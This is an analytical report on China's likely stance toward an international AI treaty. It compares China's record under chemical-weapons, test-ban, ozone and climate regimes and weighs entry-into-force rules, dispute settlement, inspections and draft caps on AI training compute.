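| Military AI | Outside its scope | National defence is outside its scope |

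China did not help to draft the European convention, so it could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. China is unlikely to apply anyway because of the convention's human rights content. The convention also shows that a treaty that needs few ratifications may still take effect slowly. Magliveras counted no ratifications by August 2026, almost two years after the convention opened for signature.

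Published proposals range from general cooperation to a near-complete halt. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, starts from risks that no government can manage alone, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems. A framework convention usually sets general aims and creates institutions, leaving harder obligations to later protocols that each party may join or refuse. China could ratify the convention without joining any protocol that sets limits.

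At the other end is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the computing power used to train AI, stop certain kinds of research, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them.

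WAICO's rules on entry into force and withdrawal would not work for a treaty that caps AI training. Three states without large data centres could bring the cap into force by ratifying it, without restraining any state that has them. Leaving WAICO endangers no one, but a state leaving a cap could spend its year of notice preparing a large training run.

### Three forecasts

The estimates below are judgements based on a small record, and they assume that governments have already agreed on a text, which may be the least likely step. The five years run from the day the treaty opens for signature.

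| Treaty | Closest comparisons | China signs | China ratifies within five years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention without hard limits | Climate, biodiversity and tobacco conventions | 9 in 10 | 8 in 10 | Moderate |
| US-China agreement on warnings and accidents | Military notification agreements | 9 in 10 | 8 in 10, if it needs ratification at all | Low |
| Multilateral cap or ban with inspections | Chemical weapons convention, nuclear test ban | 7 in 10, if the United States signs | 5 in 10 if the United States ratifies, under 1 in 10 if it does not | Low |

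China's record on the climate, biodiversity and tobacco conventions is a better guide to whether it would ratify a UN framework convention on AI than its record on treaties in general. China ratified all three within two years of signing them. Like an AI framework convention, they combine broad duties with regular meetings and leave much of the detail for later. Across all subjects, China ratified about six in ten of the treaties it signed within five years of signing, but that figure includes the covenant on civil and political rights and several treaties on private law, which are less comparable.

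The chance of ratification would fall sharply if the convention also guaranteed free expression or independent oversight of police surveillance, as some democracies would want, because the covenant would then be the better comparison. China's insistence on the UN as the main channel makes such guarantees less likely, because China has many allies there on questions of sovereignty.

Ratifying a framework convention would also show little about China's willingness to accept limits later. China joined the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2002, but as a developing country it had no emissions target. In its AI proposals, China asks for a larger voice and equal opportunities for developing countries. It could seek a similar exemption in an AI protocol, even though its companies are among the world's leading AI developers.

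The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more hopeful precedent. China joined in 1991, after the parties had created a fund to help developing countries, and accepted binding cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Developing countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, and the protocol restricts trade with states that stay out. China has therefore accepted binding limits on an important industry when it received time and money and would have lost trade by refusing.

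Ratification rates for multilateral treaties are a poor guide to the prospects of a US-China agreement, because many agreements between two governments take effect on signature. Chinese law also lets the cabinet approve less important ones without the legislature. China's military agreements with the United States and Russia are better comparisons. China and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 to consult on safety at sea, and memoranda in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities and on encounters between their ships and aircraft. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and later extended that agreement.

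China rarely lets such agreements wait for ratification, but it stops using them when relations worsen. It cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Even with an agreement in force, China could leave an AI incident channel unanswered during a crisis, when the two sides would need it most.

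A bilateral cap on training would be much harder. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it has told the United States and Russia to make deep cuts in theirs first. It would probably resist any AI agreement that froze China and the United States at their present levels, since the United States has more advanced chips. A common ceiling would be easier for China to accept, because it would restrain the United States at least as much.

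Only two treaties in China's record closely resemble an AI cap or ban with inspections, and China has ratified one of them. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and has since received several hundred routine inspections, though no party has yet demanded a "challenge" inspection, the kind China disliked most. It has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose inspection rules are equally intrusive.

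A cap on AI would resemble the nuclear test ban more than the chemical weapons ban, because it would restrict a capability that the great powers value, whereas chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal by 1993. China also wanted the chemical weapons ban partly because Japan had abandoned such weapons on Chinese territory. An AI cap would offer China no benefit as specific, but it could protect China against an American system that escaped control or gave the United States a decisive military lead.

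China would enter talks on an AI treaty much closer to the United States in technical capability than it was during the test ban negotiations. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked behind only two American models on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models. This could make China more willing to sign, because a country near the front loses less from a common cap, or less willing, because it has more reason to think that it could win. China signed the test ban while far behind, so a technical disadvantage would not by itself keep it from signing an AI cap.

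The estimate of a five in ten chance that China ratifies if the United States does is based largely on two cases, and China ratified in one of them. That record is consistent with a chance anywhere from about two in ten to eight in ten. The low estimate if the United States doesn't ratify has better support, because the Senate has left the test ban treaty unratified for almost three decades and China hasn't ratified it either.

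### What a different entry rule would change

Suppose a cap treaty copied the test ban's rule that every named state must ratify before it takes effect, and named fifteen states that make advanced chips or host large data centres. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, the chance that all fifteen would do so would be 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21 per cent. If any ten were enough, the chance would exceed 99 per cent.

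The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, which they don't. Some would ratify because others had, while rivals might each wait for the other. It still shows why a long list of required ratifiers can keep a treaty from entering into force even when almost every state on it is willing. The test ban treaty's list has 44 states, compared with the 15 assumed here.

If only the United States and China had to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, less important states could no longer block it, but either of those two still could. If the Senate had a 30 per cent chance of approving the treaty, and China then had a 50 per cent chance of following, the chance of both joining would be only 15 per cent, however many other states were ready.

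If a treaty takes effect only after every state on a list ratifies it, a government on that list can't be bound while a listed rival stays free. China has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty despite this protection. The rule also sets no deadline, so a government can postpone its decision for decades without ever refusing.

Requiring fewer ratifications for an AI treaty to take effect would give countries a deadline for joining. China and the United States both joined the chemical weapons ban just before it took effect. Countries that stayed out after that faced trade restrictions and had no say in running the ban's new organisation.

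Without that kind of pressure, a low threshold can produce a treaty that none of the states it was meant to restrain have joined. The treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in January 2021 after fifty ratifications, none of them by a nuclear-armed state. An AI cap would probably need rules on selling chips or computing services to countries outside the treaty. In its 2023 initiative, China opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". It would more easily accept restrictions that all parties had agreed on, as in the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, than rules that merely repeated American export controls.

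Negotiators could also base the threshold for entry into force on share of computing power. The Paris Agreement on climate change used a similar rule, requiring 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. But if one state held 60 per cent of the world's AI chips, any threshold above 40 per cent would allow that state to keep the treaty from entering into force.

Simultaneous ratification addresses the fear of going first more directly. Each legislature would approve the treaty, and the two governments would then deposit their instruments of ratification on the same day. China and the United States did something similar on 3 September 2016, when Presidents Xi and Obama together handed their countries' instruments for the Paris Agreement to the UN Secretary-General in Hangzhou. The agreement took effect two months later.

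An offer to deposit ratifications jointly would quickly expose a government that was using its rival as an excuse, though it could not make an unwilling government ratify. Speed matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. A thirty-year delay did limited harm to the test ban because nearly every government stopped testing anyway, whereas AI developers have kept training larger systems during negotiations.

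The most promising entry-into-force rule for a treaty capping AI would therefore require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states, with the two powers depositing their ratifications together. Until the treaty entered into force, both could provisionally apply its least intrusive parts, such as declaring their largest data centres. The treaty could also lapse if it had not entered into force by a fixed date. That would be risky, since a hostile government would only have to wait, but it would prevent states from remaining signatories indefinitely without ratifying, as China and the United States have done with the test ban treaty.

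### Where the forecasts are weakest

The arms control cases are few and old. China signed both the chemical weapons ban and the test ban in the 1990s, when it was much weaker and wanted to enter international institutions, including the WTO. Under Xi it has joined the Paris Agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty and the high seas agreement, but no new arms control treaty with intrusive inspections. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a government that now wants to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. Such a government could be more willing to accept a treaty it helped write, or better able to keep hard limits out of one.

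AI's commercial importance further weakens the nuclear comparison. Nuclear tests had no commercial market, and banning them closed no factories. A cap on AI training would restrict private companies in an industry that China's government counts on for growth, and inspectors might see the secrets of firms that do no weapons work. The WTO and the ozone treaty show that China will accept binding rules with large economic effects, but in both cases it gained or kept access to trade.

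China's preference for open models adds a difficulty that no earlier treaty had. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can copy and alter them. Weights are the numerical values that make a trained model work. Chatham House argues that this openness and low prices underpin China's AI diplomacy, and the 2023 initiative calls for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms. A serious cap would probably restrict the release of the most powerful models' weights, because no inspector can recall them once they are published. China would then have to limit the open models it has been offering to developing countries.

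That policy may change for other reasons. Although Asia Society found that the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, other reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. These restrictions would remove part of the conflict with a treaty. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that open weights spread quickly but leave their developers with little pricing power. Companies that earn little from open models might not fight hard to keep releasing them.

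The United States may prevent all these forecasts from being tested. In November 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A later president could sign a treaty but fail to win the two-thirds Senate vote it needs. A president could also bypass the Senate, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but a successor could then withdraw. China would have good reason to doubt an American commitment made that way, and an easy public excuse for withholding its own.

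American refusal also makes China's statements harder to interpret. A government that expects the United States to block binding rules can call for them at no risk, whether or not it would accept them. The new US-China dialogue could provide better evidence before anyone drafts a treaty. For example, China could agree there to a deadline, set in hours, for reporting any AI system that escapes its developer's control. That duty would be specific enough for a violation to be visible. China has not yet accepted any duty on AI that is nearly as specific.

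## How could an AI treaty settle disputes if China refuses courts?

An AI treaty could leave courts out, as arms control treaties do. Vermeer and Akande say that disarmament treaties do not give the ICJ or arbitrators compulsory jurisdiction because the subject is so close to national security. These treaties often rely on reports and inspections instead, and the stronger ones add a council of member states that considers suspected violations. China has accepted this arrangement before, so its refusal of courts would be a smaller obstacle to a cap on AI training than its general record suggests.

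Other kinds of AI treaty might still include a court clause. Vermeer and Akande found that, in recent decades, most new treaties that let parties sue one another at the ICJ unless they opt out have dealt with crime, corruption and terrorism, where the offender is usually a private person rather than a government. A treaty against criminal misuse of AI could easily copy such a clause, and so could a treaty on reporting AI accidents. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents lets a party take a dispute to arbitration or to the ICJ, but China excluded that provision when it joined and would almost certainly do the same again.

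### A complaint under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. The convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes* requires parties that disagree about the treaty to consult and choose a peaceful method together. The ICJ can hear the dispute only if both agree. The convention has a separate and much more demanding procedure for suspected cheating.

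A party can begin by asking the suspected party for an explanation, which is due within ten days. In October 2021, 45 parties questioned Russia this way about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, mostly with questions of its own.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a dissatisfied party can take its question to the Executive Council, on which 41 of the 193 parties sit. The Council forwards the question to the suspected party within a day, and that party again has ten days to answer. If doubts remain after 60 days, the complaining party can request a special session of all the parties.

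It can also skip these steps and demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in the accused state's territory. IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, called this the most significant part of the convention. The Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members (31 of the 41) consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accused gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It may then negotiate over the boundary of the site and cover equipment that has nothing to do with the complaint, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival.

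The Council reviews the inspectors' report. It can vote, by a two-thirds majority, to ask the violator to correct the violation by a set date. The conference of all the parties can suspend the violator's rights under the treaty and recommend joint measures, such as sanctions. In the most serious cases, either body can take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions, and China is one of the five permanent members that can veto them.

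Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to any of its articles, so China could not opt out of a provision as it had under the Convention against Torture, when it rejected the expert committee's power to open inquiries. China still ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, adding a declaration against the abuse of inspections that left its duties unchanged. The United States got around the ban with a 1998 implementing law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection if it might threaten national security. Forbidding reservations therefore keeps a state's legal duty whole but does not guarantee inspectors access to a military site.

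China has also used the Council to pursue its own grievance over the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned on Chinese territory. Japan could not destroy them by the 2012 deadline, and the Council let the work continue under regular review. According to the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, the Council examined a progress report in 2024 and another in March 2026, when Japan's delegation briefed the members (OPCW, 2024; OPCW, 2026). No court has ordered Japan to do any of this. China has a stake in a compliance body that makes a rival report on its progress every few months.

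### The test ban, nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaties

The dispute article of the nuclear test-ban treaty is nearly a copy of the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vermeer and Akande point out that both treaties also let their governing bodies ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. Neither treaty allows reservations to its articles. They differ most on inspections. A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes out of 51, so every abstention helps the accused state, the opposite of its effect under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test-ban rule is much closer to what China wanted.

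Under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, arbitrators handle some questions and a political body handles others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signs an agreement with each country it inspects. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, either side can take a dispute over the agreement's meaning to arbitration, but the arbitrators may not review a finding of non-compliance. The agency's Board of Governors makes those findings. Its 35 member states normally decide such matters by simple majority and report violations to the Security Council.

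As a recognised nuclear power, China opens only selected facilities to the agency. On the Board, it has mostly judged other countries. It voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, but in June 2025 it was one of three members that voted against a new finding that Iran had broken its obligations.

Environmental treaties usually combine an opt-in court clause with a committee that tries to help states comply. The ozone convention of 1985 is typical. Its dispute clause, UNEP's *Article 11*, requires the parties to negotiate and then allows them to bring in a mediator if both agree. Arbitration or the ICJ is compulsory only for states that have accepted it in writing, which China has not. If the parties have not accepted the same procedure, either can send the dispute to a conciliation commission, whose recommendation is not binding. China rejected this kind of conciliation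 under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but accepted it under the ozone convention, which allows no reservations.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments use a different procedure in practice. Any party can report doubts about another's compliance, the secretariat can raise a problem, and a government can report its own failure. A committee of ten parties looks for a solution and reports to the full meeting of the parties. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a warning or suspend the party's rights, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The parties restricted its exports of them over its objection and tied aid to its progress. Russia stopped producing the main ones a few years late.

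China has faced a similar suspicion. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government increased inspections, prosecuted some producers and built up its own monitoring. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, without a lawsuit or even a formal finding against China. This is the most encouraging case for an AI treaty, because outsiders detected a hidden violation in China and the government corrected it. But the violators were mostly small foam and chemical businesses, whose profits mattered far less to the state than a leading AI model would.

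### What the draft AI treaties propose

None of the published drafts that would cap AI training gives a court compulsory jurisdiction, so China would have no court clause to opt out of. The drafts differ in who decides whether a party has cheated.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes settling disputes only by consultation, in which parties negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, with no deadline. Parties would also promise to report to the Security Council anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI, to set up a hotline between leaders, and to negotiate later over an inspection agency. China could accept these terms without a reservation. It has already accepted a similar consultation clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 29 of the Council of Europe convention on AI is hardly stronger, since it also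 lets the parties choose the method, with their regular conference as one option.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is much more detailed. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the complaint, it goes to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council can order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make a violator give up AI chips. It can also send inspectors to a suspected site, which the host country must open within 24 hours.

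Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most important rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, whereas theirs needs a consensus of the Council to start. On a Council of only the United States and China, either country could block any inspection of itself unless the treaty barred the accused country from voting.

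*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligent AI, proposes a different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect ten more members. Eight of the fifteen votes would be enough to approve an inspection or find a violation. No member would have a veto, but an accused member could still vote.

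China would prefer the two-member council, which gives it equal status with the United States and protects it from being outvoted. It would resist decisions by a bare majority. In 2018, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let their organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. China voted against, and its diplomats regularly ask that body to return to consensus. But China has stayed in the convention and taken part in its Council after losing such votes. In WAICO, its own AI organisation, it accepted decisions by a two-thirds majority.

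China is unlikely to object to the short deadlines. Its free trade agreement with Serbia lets one side request an arbitral tribunal if the other has not answered a request for talks within ten days.

China would almost certainly also reject Article XII of both drafts, which lets a party with credible evidence of a serious violation take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The Council would review these actions only afterwards, and the other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. China has long opposed sanctions and the use of force without the Security Council's approval, partly because it has a veto there. It is very unlikely to give up its right to object to an American strike on its own territory. The drafters reply that states would act in self-defence anyway and that written limits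 would restrain them, which may be true but doesn't make the article easier for China to accept.

### An undeclared training run

All three drafts limit a training run to 10^24 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Suppose China has joined such a treaty and the United States suspects a Chinese company of an undeclared run of 4 × 10^24 operations. According to Scher and colleagues, that is about how many it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

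Suppose also that the company used the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At half their top speed, the chips would together perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass the treaty's limit in two and a third days and finish the run in a little over nine. The run would probably be over before anyone lodged a complaint, and the dispute would be about what to do with the chips and the finished model.

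If the treaty copied the corruption convention's court clause, which lets countries opt out, and China ratified with its usual reservation, the American complaint could not become a case because neither country could sue the other. Without the reservation, the United States would have to negotiate and then spend up to six months trying to organise an arbitration before it could go to court. In six months, the same chips could complete more than seventy further runs at the limit.

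Once a case reaches the ICJ, the judges can issue urgent orders. In March 2022, within three weeks of Ukraine's application, they ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, and Russia ignored the order. A country that wins a final judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but a permanent member that loses can veto enforcement. The United States did so in October 1986, after it lost to Nicaragua. China could do the same after losing a case over AI.

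**A council could decide by majority.** Under the fifteen-member version, the United States would notify China, which would have five days to explain. If eight members then voted for an inspection, inspectors could be at the site about a week after the complaint. The procedure would stall if China refused to let them in. The draft also requires the accused country to approve the inspection team, so China could object to individual inspectors. The parties would draw up lists of inspectors in advance to prevent this.

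Eight council members could treat a refusal as evidence, find a violation and call for sanctions. China could veto a Security Council resolution making those sanctions compulsory, but it could not stop other parties from imposing their own. Countries that make advanced chips or the machines for manufacturing them could stop selling them to China. This would hurt China, though less each year as its own chip industry improves. Meanwhile, the company could copy the trained model onto a few drives, and the council could not recover it by a vote.

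In the two-member version, China could block the inspection itself. The United States could then turn to trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Under the draft, such measures come before any protective action, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. But a nine-day training run is easy to call time-sensitive. If the United States had credible evidence, it could use that exception to move quickly from a blocked vote to a strike on a nuclear-armed country, which would be more dangerous than having no enforcement.

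**With consultation alone**, the United States would call the hotline to complain about a data centre, and China might reply that it was being used for weather forecasting. The complaint could stall there, because China would face no deadline and would not have to admit inspectors. China could suggest mediation, but that is voluntary even under the convention that founded the International Organization for Mediation.

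The United States could report its suspicion to the Security Council. China could not prevent a debate, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as putting a subject on the agenda, though it could veto any binding demand. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met after every veto to discuss it, so China would have to defend its vote in public, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

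The veto would protect only the five permanent members and states they choose to shield. If no permanent member shielded the accused country, the Security Council could order sanctions or demand that the country admit inspectors. A cap on training would therefore be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to restrain.

Negotiators have got around the Security Council veto before. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came with a "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and none could use its veto to block their return. China voted for the resolution containing this rule. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, China and Russia tried and failed to win a delay, and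 the sanctions returned that September. Both countries called the return legally invalid. Since China disputed the result even after accepting the rule for Iran, it would be unlikely to accept a snapback that could be used against it.

### Is a treaty without a court weak?

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since it took effect. The United States has publicly accused several parties, including Russia and Iran, of violating the convention, so a lack of suspicion cannot be the reason. The organisation still prepares for such an inspection, and its readiness was on the Council's agenda in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

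A government that suspects a violation has good reasons not to request a challenge inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accused seems innocent. A persuasive request may also reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. These reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI, since American and Chinese data centres hold valuable commercial secrets and a finished model is easier to hide than a chemical plant. An AI treaty should therefore rely mainly on regular monitoring of declared data centres, which can start without an accusation, rather than on challenge inspections.

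But governments rarely use court clauses either. Vermeer and Akande note that the ICJ's website lists almost 300 treaties with clauses about its jurisdiction, and that states have brought cases under only a few of them. Nobody has ever started a case under the four UN treaties on refugees and stateless people, though all four allow it. An unused procedure may still deter violations, but the lack of cases doesn't show whether it has.

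The results are a better test. By July 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 by five years and the United States missed it by eleven, but the other parties let them continue under closer reporting. A court might have found both in breach, but it could hardly have made them destroy their stockpiles faster.

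Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American attack, then declared some of its chemical weapons and kept others. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's earlier use of chemical weapons. Five weeks later, on 4 April, there was a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The attack and the American missile strike that followed raised tensions in both the Security Council and the convention's own Council (IDSA, 2017).

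The convention's own bodies went further, because no state has a veto in them. In July 2020 the Executive Council demanded that Syria declare its remaining weapons and cooperate with investigators, in a decision quoted by HSToday. China and two other members voted against it. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, again over China's opposition. The suspension achieved little until the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and its successor began to work with the inspectors. The procedure established who was responsible and imposed a penalty, but the penalty was far too small to change the behavior of a government fighting for survival.

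North Korea exposed a different weakness. In 1993 it refused an inspection that the IAEA had demanded after other governments supplied intelligence about hidden plutonium. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council. Ten years later North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors had been right to suspect it, but the other parties could not stop a country that was willing to leave the treaty and bear the sanctions.

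Compared with the ozone cases, these failures suggest that compliance depends less on who judges than on whether the other parties can detect a violation and control something the violator needs. Russia needed aid and export markets in 1995. China's leaders had little reason to protect illegal foam producers in 2018. Courts face the same limits, as China's rejection of the South China Sea award shows, but a court's reasoned legal judgment is harder to dismiss as politics than a vote by rival governments.

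Detection is the less certain of the two for AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Scher and colleagues are confident about large data centres but warn that monitoring will get harder as developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips. If that happens, a court would be no more useful than a council, because neither would have evidence to consider.

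### What China would probably accept

The estimates below are judgements based on how China has treated similar clauses. They assume that China otherwise wants the treaty and has only to decide whether to accept the clause.

| Clause | China's most likely response | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, with the ICJ only by mutual consent | Accept | 19 in 20 |
| Court or arbitration, opt-in | Join without opting in | 19 in 20 |
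| Court or arbitration, opt-out | Join with a reservation | 19 in 20 |
| Court or arbitration, no reservations allowed | Refuse the treaty | 7 in 10 |
| Council that finds violations by a two-thirds majority and recommends measures | Accept | 8 in 10 |
| Inspections that need a majority vote to start | Accept | 6 in 10 |
| Inspections that go ahead unless a large majority stops them | Accept | 4 in 10 |
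| Right of other parties to use force against a violator | Refuse the treaty | 19 in 20 |

The estimate for a compulsory court is lower than China's opt-outs alone would suggest, because China has accepted tribunals in trade and maritime treaties when it could not get the treaty without them. It has never accepted one in a treaty that limits weapons. The estimates for inspections are the least certain, because China accepted the stricter kind in 1997, when it was weaker and inspectors were unlikely to visit a Chinese company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

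Negotiators would gain little by insisting on a court. The United States would probably refuse one too, and the demand could use up goodwill they need for inspections. They should press instead for a rule that an accused country cannot vote on its own case, which China has already accepted for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They should also write the penalties into the treaty, for example by letting a two-thirds majority suspend a violator's right to buy chips from other parties. China could not veto such a penalty, because it would not need Security Council approval.

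The council could still give judges a small role by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion on how to read a disputed term, such as whether further training of an old model counts as a new run. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, would have to approve the request. Neither the chemical weapons body nor the test-ban organisation has used this power. But China has taken part in advisory proceedings, and it has less reason to fear an opinion that does not bind it.

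China might even accept binding arbitration over secrets that inspectors leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a commission for disputes about breaches of confidentiality. Chinese AI companies would have as much to lose from a leak as American ones, so China could expect to bring such claims as well as face them. China has mostly accepted arbitrators in trade and investment, where it could also expect to be on either side of a claim.
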